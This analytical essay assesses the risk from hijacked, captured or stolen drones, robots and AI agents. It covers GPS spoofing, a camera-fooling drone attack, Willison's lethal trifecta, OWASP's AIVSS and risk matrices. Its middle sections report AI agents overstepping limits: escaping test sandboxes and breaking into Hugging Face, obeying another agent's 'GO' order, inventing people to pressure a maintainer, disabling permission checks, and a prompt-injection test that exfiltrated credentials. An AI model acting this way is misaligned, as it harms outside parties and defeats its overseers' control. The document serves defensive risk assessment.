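Iranian officials first said that air defences had shot down the US drone. But an unnamed Iranian engineer said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* that Iran had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. Iran then sent false GPS signals, he said, so that the drone landed where Iran wanted while its navigation indicated somewhere else. Silicon UK reports that he claimed this worked without breaking the control link's encryption.

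A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous", and American officials blamed a malfunction. American aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial sensors, which track the drone's own movement and can't be fooled by a false radio signal. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) adds that the drone's procedure for a lost link did not include landing by itself at its home base, which the engineer's account seems to require.

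A malfunction doesn't easily explain the condition of the aircraft. Schneier (2011), in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, judged from the photographs that it had neither crashed nor been shot down. He thought its fail-safe mechanisms must have failed, since otherwise it would have flown home. Both governments had reasons to distort the story, because Iran wanted to look capable and the United States did not want to publicize a weakness. The public evidence doesn't settle what happened, so the case is a poor basis for estimating how easily an enemy can steer a military drone by GPS.

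Iran's capture of an RQ-170 drone is useful evidence about the consequences of losing an aircraft. Iran later developed two drones from it, the Shahed 171 and the Saegheh. Iranian lawmakers said they were close to breaking into the aircraft's "secret code", but a copied airframe doesn't prove that they recovered its software or data. Encryption could have protected the data without preventing Iran from copying the airframe.

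### Luring a drone with an umbrella

Computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, have since demonstrated a way to capture a drone without using radio. Many drones can follow a person by camera and keep a set distance. UC Irvine (2026) describes an umbrella with a pattern that the drone's neural network interprets as a person moving away. The drone flies closer to restore the distance, but the pattern still looks like a person moving away, so the drone keeps approaching until it is near enough for someone to catch it with a net or make it crash.

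The FlyTrap attack worked on three drones that anyone can buy: HoverAir's X1 and two DJI models, the Neo and the Mini 4 Pro. It combines two kinds of takeover that are usually separate, because the attacker hijacks the drone through its camera input and then physically captures it. Encrypting the control link would not help, because the attacker never uses it.

A person being followed by a drone can use FlyTrap against it, whether that person is a smuggler at a border or somebody trying to get rid of a stalker's drone. All three models were small camera drones, so the result doesn't carry over directly to military aircraft tracking targets from much farther away or with other sensors. Shaoyuan Xie, who led the work, argues that police and security agencies should reconsider using such drones in critical settings. At the least, they should assume that the people they follow may capture the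 drone.

### Designing for capture

Military suppliers increasingly start from that assumption. Mercury Systems' *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026) recommends standard anti-tamper measures: encrypting stored data, isolating sensitive components in hardware, and using secure boot, which makes the processor run only software with a valid digital signature. On the Go2, properly implemented encryption would have made the copied storage unreadable, and secure boot would have rejected the altered software.

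Even a protected drone needs its encryption keys to use its own data, so a captor who takes it while it is switched on has a chance of extracting them. Mercury Systems, which sells technology to protect drones, overstates the protection when it says that such a drone "yields nothing of value" even to an enemy with full control of its computer. The RQ-170 aircraft itself was also valuable, apart from its data.

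The company also recommends rapid erasure, in which the drone destroys its data when it loses contact or detects tampering. But loss of contact is a poor sign of capture. CSIS lists terrain, distance, the curvature of the Earth and jamming as causes of a broken link, so a drone that erases its data every time it loses contact will soon be useless.

Whether erasure is worthwhile depends on the chance p that a drone out of contact is really in enemy hands, the loss L if the enemy reads its contents, and the cost C of erasing them for nothing. If erasure always works, it pays when

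pL > (1 − p)C.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of a drone's losses of contact is due to enemy capture. Erasing data at every loss of contact is then worthwhile only if a capture without erasure would do more than 99 times as much harm as a needless erasure. That may be true for a secret key the owner can reload in minutes, but probably not for the flight software, since erasing it could bring the drone down on somebody's house or deliver the wreck to the enemy.

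An enemy can also trigger the erasure. Jamming a drone is much easier than capturing it and breaking its encryption, so if a lost link wipes the mission plan, a cheap jammer can defeat the mission. If the fleet accepts a remote erase command, an attacker who obtains the authority to send it could disable every machine at once.

Designers can have the agent erase its data only when several signs of capture occur together, such as a lost link, an unplanned landing and an opened case. This reduces false alarms but gives a captor more ways to prevent the erasure, for instance by cutting the power before the last sign appears. Designers can counter this by keeping the decryption key only in memory that loses its contents without power, so that cutting the power destroys the key and leaves the data unreadable. A brief power failure in flight would also destroy the key, so the functions needed for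 a safe landing have to work without it.

### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2012 version directed designers to consider "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), refers to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The new wording is broader, since an enemy can interfere with a weapon without controlling it. Hardware and software must have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the possible consequences, and the military services must keep monitoring whether fielded weapons resist interference.

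The directive doesn't specify how long a captured weapon should resist tampering, and it doesn't mention erasure. It lists jamming, spoofing and cyberattacks among the causes of failure, but its goal in minimising failure is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against the wrong people or objects, to acceptable levels. If an enemy captures a weapon and dismantles it without firing it, there may be no such engagement. The anti-tamper requirement still applies, but the directive's main test of success doesn't measure the loss.

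The directive also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy software can be reprogrammed quickly to correct unintended behaviour. A captor could use the same feature unless the weapon can verify that changes come from its owner. Secure boot and signed updates largely solve this problem, provided the signing key is not stored on the weapon. CVE-2026-1442 shows what can happen when an attacker can reach the secrets that protect updates.

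The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities or unarmed machines, such as an RQ-170 surveillance drone or a robot dog on guard duty. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that selects targets and directs many drones at once. That would also make sense for security, because an attacker who took over the software could redirect the whole fleet without capturing any of the drones.

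In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The update was due by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December.

From January 20, 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require that malicious interference with the control systems of machines, including civilian robots, not lead to a dangerous situation, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*, a Japanese trade report. This requirement addresses attacks such as driving a robot into a bystander. A stolen robot that stands still while someone copies its keys is not dangerous in that sense, even if those keys give access to every other robot in the fleet.

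## How much harm could an agent do in hostile hands?

The harm from a takeover depends on six things: the agent's ability, its reach, how fast it works, how many copies the attacker controls, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how long the owner takes to notice. An assessor can estimate each separately.

The factors that matter most depend on how the attacker gained control. An owner can end a hijacking, so the agent's reach and the time to detection matter most. Ability and the number of copies matter more when the weights are stolen, because nobody can recall them. For a robot, reach also includes whatever its body can lift, break or drive into.

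### What the agent is able to do

Testers measure an agent's ability by setting it hard tasks and counting its successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit flaws in software. By July 2026, at least one of its models had produced a correct answer to 700 of them. Both organisations reduce the usual safeguards for these tests to find out the most a model can do. The results are therefore a better guide to a stolen model than to a hijacked one, which still has its owner's filters around it.

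Another way to judge the harm is to study real attackers. Anthropic (2026) estimates how much more harm criminals did with its models than they would have done without them, in terms of speed, scale and depth. This is closer to marginal risk than a test score is, but it requires guessing what the same criminals would have achieved on their own.

Two tests that went wrong in July 2026 provide evidence from real systems. OpenAI ran ExploitGym in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited unknown flaws in a shared internal service, reached the internet and began searching other companies' systems for answers. On the weekend of July 11, they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder spread from one machine to several internal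 clusters and gained access to credentials and a limited set of internal data. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it is still unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

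In both incidents, the agents were pursuing tasks their testers had set, by means nobody had authorised. No hostile party had taken control of them. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, therefore places the incidents at Level 2 on a scale for loss of control. The incidents show that agents of this generation can find new flaws in well-run systems, combine them into a break-in and try to deceive people along the way. A hostile party that took over such an agent would have at least these abilities to use.

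The figure of ten runs in 122 is a poor guide to what would happen in hostile hands. It measures how often agents did these things unasked, whereas an attacker would ask every time. The figure is also distorted because some agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. It is more useful to ask how often the attacks would succeed. The most serious attacks that AISI reported failed, but AISI adds that several failed only narrowly, because a person was alert, and that no technical barrier would have stopped them otherwise.

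A hijacker would also face obstacles that were missing from these tests. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions. Nobody was trying to override those instructions in the comparison, so the protection may be weaker against an attacker, and someone who stole the model could leave them out. Training can also remove some of the restraint in the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. The model then showed a tendency to break out of a simulated test environment and attack simulated outside companies. Anthropic's public models did not go nearly as far in the same simulations.

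### What the agent can reach

An owner can estimate an agent's reach by listing its accounts, files, tools and network connections, and what each permits. The list is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Cowork, an office agent that could connect only to approved internet addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own service, which the agent needs in order to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving every function available there.

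*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), by the programmer Simon Willison, describes a quick test that practitioners use to find the most dangerous combinations of properties. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker hides instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them, collecting the private data and sending it out. This kind of theft fails if any of the three properties is missing.

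Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. If it needs to do all three, its actions should be approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. Meta's rule is stricter than Willison's test because it also counts changes that send nothing out, such as deleting a file.

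The agent that manages a sales team's inbox reads messages from strangers, can search years of customer correspondence, and sends replies, so it fails both tests. Its owner could restrict it in several ways.

| Version of the email agent | Willison's test | Rule of Two | What a hijacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads outside email, searches the archive, sends replies | Fails | Fails without approval | Send customers' data to a stranger |
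| As above, but can only delete and label messages, not send them | Passes | Fails without approval | Hide or destroy important messages |
| As above, but can only read and summarise | Passes | Passes | Mislead the team with a false summary |
| Searches the archive and sends replies, but reads only colleagues' email | Passes | Passes | Very little, unless the attacker controls or fools a colleague |
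| Reads outside email and replies, but has no archive or other private data | Passes | Passes | Send false promises in the company's name |

So an agent can pass both tests and still do harm. Willison made this point about Meta's rule, noting that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without any private data. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent lacks a property. Even displaying a picture in a summary may count as communicating externally, because the program requests the picture from a server and the request can contain stolen text.

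Even if only trusted colleagues can instruct an agent, an attacker can trick one of them into giving it a harmful instruction. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's staff by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, its coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the agent's own user, the defences against hidden instructions had nothing to detect. Anthropic believes that only limits on the agent's file access and outgoing connections would have worked.

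The main objection to both tests is that useful agents need all three properties. A sales assistant that can't read customers' messages, look up their orders or reply to them saves very little work. Human approval is a weak solution, because people tire of it. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its requests for permission, and that they paid less attention as they received more of them. Another option is to divide the work between two agents. One could read the outside email and pass only a customer number and a delivery date to the other, which has access to the archive. This helps as long as the second agent also treats what it receives as untrusted.

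The objection is correct about usefulness, but the tests still identify which agents need other protection. Their greater weakness as measures of harm is that they give only a yes or no, so an agent with access to a club's lunch orders fails in the same way as one with access to a hospital's patient records.

Neither test covers what an attacker could do beyond the agent itself. In the Binance theft of October 2026, the hijacked AI tool helped the attackers take over two engineers' devices, one of which held a permission they needed. An assessor who looked only at the tool's own permissions might have missed the risk to customers' money. To find such paths, an assessor has to ask what an attacker could take over from each system the agent touches, then repeat the question for each system the attacker could take over.

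Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the other steps of the theft needed no AI. In Segal's view, the new element was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. This fits the public account, since fake job interviews and infected downloads are old methods. It also means the tool's position inside the company mattered far more than its intelligence. It is less clear how much the tool added, because nobody has shown whether the attackers could have reached the two devices without it. If they could have done so easily, its marginal risk was small even though the loss was enormous.

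### Speed and numbers

Hugging Face's record of the July intrusion contains more than 17,000 events, or about six a minute if they all happened in one 48-hour weekend. The speed of an attack matters mainly in relation to the speed of the defence. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the record in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run itself. An owner who plans to rely on a commercial model in an emergency should therefore check beforehand that its safeguards will allow this work.

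A hijacking usually gives the attacker one agent or one session, unless the same text works on many victims. Someone who steals the model can run as many copies as the available chips allow. But the number of copies is only a rough guide to the harm, because agents can help or hinder each other. The OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages, divided up the work and built on each other's discoveries. They also got in each other's way, and one complained that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its queue.

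Some of the agents also took orders from each other. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Other agents that read the same message board refused to take part. A hostile party that controlled one agent in such a group could perhaps direct several others without hijacking them. Zhang and colleagues list this spread of harmful instructions between agents among the dangers that fixing a single agent does not remove. When agents share messages or files, it is safer to assume that a takeover of one exposes the rest.

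### Stopping the harm and undoing it

To estimate reversibility, an owner can go through the actions available to the agent and ask who could undo each one, how long it would take and what it would cost. A company with good backups can restore a deleted file in an hour. It can cancel a stolen password in minutes, but that doesn't undo what the thief has already done with it. A bank may be able to recall a payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final, and a company can't take back a customer list that a competitor has seen. Some irreversible actions are easy to rule out. Cowork, for example, has a setting that lets the agent read and change files in a folder but not delete them.

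Time to detection matters most when the harm builds up. If an agent does harm at a steady rate r, the total is

r × (time to notice + time to stop it).

Suppose a hijacked agent copies 200 customer records an hour, and its owner needs an hour to stop it after noticing. The agent will copy 200 records if the owner notices at once, but 14,600 if the owner takes three days to notice. If the agent instead makes a single large payment, noticing quickly helps only if somebody can still reverse the payment.

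Recent incidents without an attacker give some idea of how long detection takes.

| Incident | Time before the responsible organisation noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's agents act against real targets, July 2026 | Up to three days | An alert about unusual outgoing data |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Eight days | An alert about unusual use of credentials |
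| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to an outside system, January 2026 | About seven months | A second search of old test records |
| An agent deletes jobs on an Anthropic cluster | Not public | The jobs were missing |

AISI stopped its agents about an hour after the alert, so nearly all the delay was in noticing. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled the first security incident in July did not know what this meant. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic missed the January case in its first search because it had not realised that another set of tests also had internet access.

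The deleted jobs are the most worrying case for anyone who expects to notice a takeover, because people noticed the agent only through the damage it did. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused this agent to start others with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted the jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because there is no record.

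Anthropic might never have noticed a hijacker who used the same agent only to copy data. The missing record would also have made it hard to tell afterwards whether an attack or an accident had occurred. The owner needs to correct the instructions after either, but after an attack it also has to find out what the attacker took and whether he left anything behind. According to thezvi, the company admitted in its August report that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

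An owner can estimate detection time by staging a harmless takeover and timing the response. The exercise should include an attack that breaks nothing, since such an attack may leave the agent's records looking normal. Containment can also slow detection. Cowork originally ran inside a sealed virtual computer, which limited the damage the agent could do but also prevented companies' security software from monitoring it. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity records afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

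### Does a more capable agent carry more risk?

Anthropic divides the risk of using its agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. It says better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely. For example, only about 5–6% of attackers who adapted their attacks over 100 attempts hijacked Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also says the possible damage has grown with the agents' abilities and access. The total risk rises if the possible damage grows faster than the likelihood of failure falls.

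Upgrading an agent's model could plausibly make its owner safer from casual attackers but less safe from determined ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a hijacked Claude Fable 5.1 would do twice as much harm as a hijacked Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's September tests, 15 ordinary attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5, so switching to Fable 5.1 would reduce the expected harm from those attempts by more than half. But the strongest automated attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5. Against that attacker, the same switch would increase the expected harm by about a quarter.

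Ability and resistance to hijacking are only weakly related across developers, so ability alone doesn't explain the better resistance. Anthropic also finds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A hijacker would benefit from that skill.

How much more harm a more capable agent could do depends on its job. If an agent can only approve refunds of up to $50, a more capable model can't approve larger ones, so the owner should choose the model that best resists hijacking. If the agent can run programs on a company's network, ability matters much more, because a capable agent can use a little access to gain a lot, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. For this kind of work, a more capable model may be the riskier choice even if it is harder to hijack.

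Owners also tend to respond to better agents by giving them more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. This makes its developers more productive. But although the agent is less likely to be hijacked, a hijacking could now do much more damage, which may cancel some or all of the gain in security.

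Greater ability brings no such benefit against theft. A model's resistance to hidden instructions doesn't protect its weights, and a more capable model is both more attractive to steal and more dangerous once stolen. Restricting who can use the model doesn't help much either if a more widely available product has the same weights. ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic's generally available Fable 5 has the same weights as its invitation-only Mythos 5. The two differ in the filters around them, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

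## Can the criteria be combined into one measure of risk?

An owner can combine the likelihood of a takeover and the harm it would do into one figure, the expected loss in an average year. This figure helps the owner compare agents and defences, but its largest part often depends on the number the owner knows least well. With scores or verbal ratings, the owner doesn't have to state that number, but it remains just as uncertain.

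### Expected loss

To calculate expected loss, an assessor takes each route to a takeover and multiplies three numbers: the chance that somebody makes a serious attempt this year, the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the loss if it does. Adding the results for all the routes gives

expected loss = Σ (chance of an attempt × chance of success × loss).

A hypothetical water utility has an agent that plans maintenance and can start and stop pumps. A hijacker could make the agent run several pumps until they fail, which would cost $10 million. A thief who stole the agent's server would have the agent, its maps of the pipe network and its stored passwords. The thief could study them for months and then cut off the city's water for weeks, which would cost $400 million.

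| Route | Chance of a serious attempt in a year | Chance of success | Yearly chance of a takeover | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 50% | 10% | 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Capture | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | $400 million | $2.0 million |
| Total | | | | | $2.5 million |

The ease of reprogramming affects the last two columns. If the captured agent refuses to help plan the attack and the thief can't train the refusals away, the average loss from a capture may be well under $400 million. The table doesn't include the agent's benefits, since those are weighed against the risk.

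Doubling the yearly chance of capture from 0.5% to 1% raises the expected loss from $2.5 million to $4.5 million, while doubling the chance of hijacking raises it only to $3.0 million. So the total depends mostly on the chance of capture. The evidence for that estimate is much worse, because it comes from expert opinion, while the estimate for hijacking comes from thousands of tests.

Experience won't soon show which estimate is right either. Suppose that 20 similar utilities run such agents for five years and nobody captures one. The probability of this clean record is about 61% if the true chance of capture at each utility is 0.5% a year, and about 37% if it is 1%. The record therefore favours the lower figure, but only slightly, and the expected losses under the two figures differ by $2 million a year.

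As with the fleet of 100 robots, the expected loss doesn't show how the losses are spread. An agent with a 25% yearly chance of a $10 million hijacking and no risk of capture has the same expected loss of $2.5 million. A utility with $50 million in reserves could survive several such hijackings, but a single $400 million loss would bankrupt it. An owner should therefore look at the worst plausible loss as well as the average.

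Adding up the risks from each route assumes that the routes don't affect each other. But a stolen copy also makes hijacking easier, so the total will be too low unless the assessor includes that extra harm in the loss from capture.

### OWASP's score for agents

Many security teams use severity scores instead of estimates in money. The usual scoring system for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An assessor answers set questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over the internet, how difficult that is, and what access the attacker needs beforehand. Other questions cover the harm to the secrecy, correctness and availability of the system and its data.

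Huang argues in *Decoding the Future of AI Security* that such systems suit conventional software but work poorly for agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has therefore developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026).

AIVSS starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do, because the same flaw is worse in an agent that can act on it. It is dangerous if an attacker can slip commands into a database behind a passive reporting tool, but the damage could be far greater if an agent can also read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

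AIVSS requires the latest version of CVSS, 4.0, which rates the harm to the flawed system separately from the harm to other systems. This distinction is important for agents because a takeover of an agent often spreads to the systems connected to it.

The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. One of OWASP's worked examples happens to involve water as well. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts down the city's supply and starts an automatic decontamination. The agent gets these marks:

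| Factor | What the assessor asks | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can it act without a person's approval? | 1.0 |
| Tools | How many powerful tools does it have? | 1.0 |
| Language | Do instructions in ordinary language drive its actions? | 0.5 |
| Context | Does it act on data about its surroundings? | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | Can the same input lead to different actions? | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Is it hard to find out why it did something? | 1.0 |
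| Persistence | Does it remember things between sessions? | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can it take on other roles or permissions? | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent | Does it work with other agents? | 1.0 |
| Self-modification | Can it change its own instructions, tools or code? | 1.0 |
| Sum | | 7.5 |

The formula for the increase is

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier,

and the final score is

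AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has published a working method, and 0.50 if no method is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the owner has tested.

The flaw in the water plant has a CVSS score of 6.9, or "medium", partly because the attacker needs a trusted machine on the local network. OWASP assumes a published method and no effective defences. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 2.26. Adding this to 6.9 gives a final score of 9.2, which is "critical".

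Two careful assessors could easily disagree about two of the marks. The agent gets full marks for self-modification because it overrides its own safety configuration, but the scoring guide gives 0.5 to an agent that can change only its instructions and configuration. It also gets full marks for working with other agents, although the example mentions only pumps and other equipment. With 0.5 on both factors, the score would be 8.9, and the rating would drop from "critical" to "high".

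The score is most useful for showing where a problem comes from. In another example, an attacker slowly shifts the goals of an online assistant over several conversations. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 but an AIVSS score of 7.1. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises the owner to restrict the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or requiring human approval, rather than concentrate on repairing the flaw. This advice is sensible for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to repair completely.

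### What the score leaves out

AIVSS rates one vulnerability at a time, so it doesn't give an agent an overall score, and OWASP warns against averaging the scores of an agent's flaws. The scores are ordinal, so they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. A flaw that scores 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 4. OWASP also advises treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are "critical". But the AIVSS formula itself adds and multiplies ordinal ratings, so the same objection applies to every score it produces.

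The score also doesn't include the chance that anyone will attack. The threat multiplier describes only how well known an attack method is. If only one intelligence service knows how to exploit a flaw, the flaw counts as having no known method, and its uplift is about half of what it would be after publication. The water plant would then score 8.1, even though a secret method held by a state may be the most dangerous kind for a water utility.

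The size of the loss also has little effect on the score. An agent that controls a village's water supply would get the same score as one that controls a large city's if both had the same flaw and the same abilities. A flaw that let someone copy a leading model's weights and one that exposed an ordinary company's confidential files would both get the highest mark for loss of confidentiality.

Strong defences also have a limited effect, reducing the score by a third at most. OWASP calls this figure provisional, and sets a limit because it thinks no defence can remove all the risk that an agent's abilities add. If a defence stopped 99 of every 100 attacks through the treatment agent, the expected loss from those attacks would fall by 99%, but the score would fall only from 9.2 to 6.1.

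The uplift also crowds the ten worked examples near the top of the scale. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, from "low" to "critical". After the uplift, seven are "critical" and three are "high". The uplifted scores would give a team with limited time less help in deciding what to do first.

### Ratings in words

The best-known ratings of whole AI systems use words. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning harm the models might do by themselves. Most of that harm therefore involves no takeover, but the method would work for takeovers too.

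As thezvi explains, Anthropic begins by defining the risk as the total expected harm that its safeguards would fail to prevent, which is very close to expected loss. It then separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and divides the second kind by whether it would appear in many situations or only in particular ones. Each of the three resulting risks is the product of the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that would get past the safeguards.

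Anthropic estimates the terms of this formula in words. It considers the expected harm from known misalignment low and likely to be mitigated. It considers undetected misalignment that appears in many situations "very unlikely", and the harm from it "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. It also expects little harm from misalignment limited to particular situations, but is less confident about this. It concludes that the combined risk is "very low".

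thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but helps only if someone can measure the factors. Words make this harder because there is no rule for multiplying them. If "very unlikely" means one in 1,000 to the writer and one in 20 to the reader, they will agree with every step of the argument and still have estimates that differ by a factor of 50.

The factors also depend on each other. Much of Anthropic's argument relies on its claim that the models are bad at hiding what they do. If that is wrong, hidden misalignment is more likely and the safeguards are less likely to stop it. thezvi objects to the words "somewhat likely" for this reason, arguing that if a model were misaligned in many situations and Anthropic had missed it, the monitoring would already have failed.

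Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of hidden misalignment is 1% and that safeguards normally stop 90% of the harm. Multiplying 1% by the remaining 10% gives 0.1%. But if the safeguards stop only 10% of the harm when misalignment is hidden, the correct figure is 0.9%, nine times as high. The formula still holds if the assessor estimates the share of harm that gets past the safeguards specifically for cases of hidden misalignment.

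### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had used nearly the same words for almost a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk to be very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* from February 2026 reached almost the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic again rated the risk as very low, this time for Mythos Preview, even though it considered the risk higher than for earlier models.

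In August, by contrast, the rating rose to "low" although the formal argument still led to "very low", because the year's security incidents had made Anthropic less sure of its reasoning. thezvi agrees with the decision and would have made it even if he had accepted every step of the argument. This is reasonable, because if an argument puts a risk at one in 10,000 but has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, the risk depends mostly on what happens if it does contain one.

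But it means the word now expresses both the size of the risk and Anthropic's confidence in its own reasoning, so someone who sees only that the rating went up can't tell which changed. The difference between "low" and "very low" is also slight. Anthropic's website has held two copies of the Mythos 5 system card with almost identical passages on alignment risk. In one, the risk "remains" very low, and in the other it remains low.

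A rating can also be wrong because nobody has checked a fact it depends on. The August report revised another of the February ratings, the one for biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. The rating changed because Anthropic learned that a safeguard it was counting on had been missing, not because the models had become more dangerous.

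The main argument for describing risk in words is that a precise number would be misleading when nobody can measure the factors. Anthropic also publishes its reasoning at length, which gives others much more to check than a bare number would. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, checked a different part of the February report in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

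Even a well-argued rating such as "low" is of limited use to an owner, though. The water utility can't add two "low" risks together or compare a "low" risk with the $300,000 a year that a defence costs.

### Cox's objections to risk matrices

Many organisations get their ratings from a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The following matrix is invented but typical:

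| Yearly chance | Loss under $1 million | Loss of $1–100 million | Loss over $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1–10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

The water utility's two risks both come out as "medium", although the expected loss from capture is four times that from hijacking. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this range compression. He calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

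A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Here, a 9% chance of losing $90 million is "medium", with an expected loss of $8.1 million, while a 1.1% chance of losing $101 million is "high", with an expected loss of $1.1 million. The owner would therefore deal with the smaller risk first. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks that are ranked in the wrong order by the matrix in a US military standard.

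Cox writes that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when more frequent hazards are generally less severe. This is his most serious finding for agents, because their risks tend to follow this pattern. Hijackings are relatively common and usually limited, while the theft of a leading model would be rare and could be disastrous.

He also objects that an owner can't use the categories to decide how to spend money, because they don't include what each defence costs or how much risk it removes. And he objects that people have to judge which category an uncertain loss belongs in, so two assessors can give the same risks opposite ratings.

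Risk matrices remain popular because they are quick to fill in and get people from different departments to discuss the same risks. Those are fair reasons to use one in a meeting, but they don't justify using its colours to set a budget. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

### When attackers respond to the defence

Replacing the categories with numbers solves most, but not all, of these problems. A second article by Cox, *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), criticises the formula in its title, which the US Department of Homeland Security used to decide which sites to protect from terrorists. The three terms are the chance of an attempt, the chance of success and the loss, as in the utility's table.

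Cox's main objection is that attackers respond to defences, which NIST's guide calls threat shifting. The chance of an attack therefore depends on the defences, so an owner can't estimate it before planning them.

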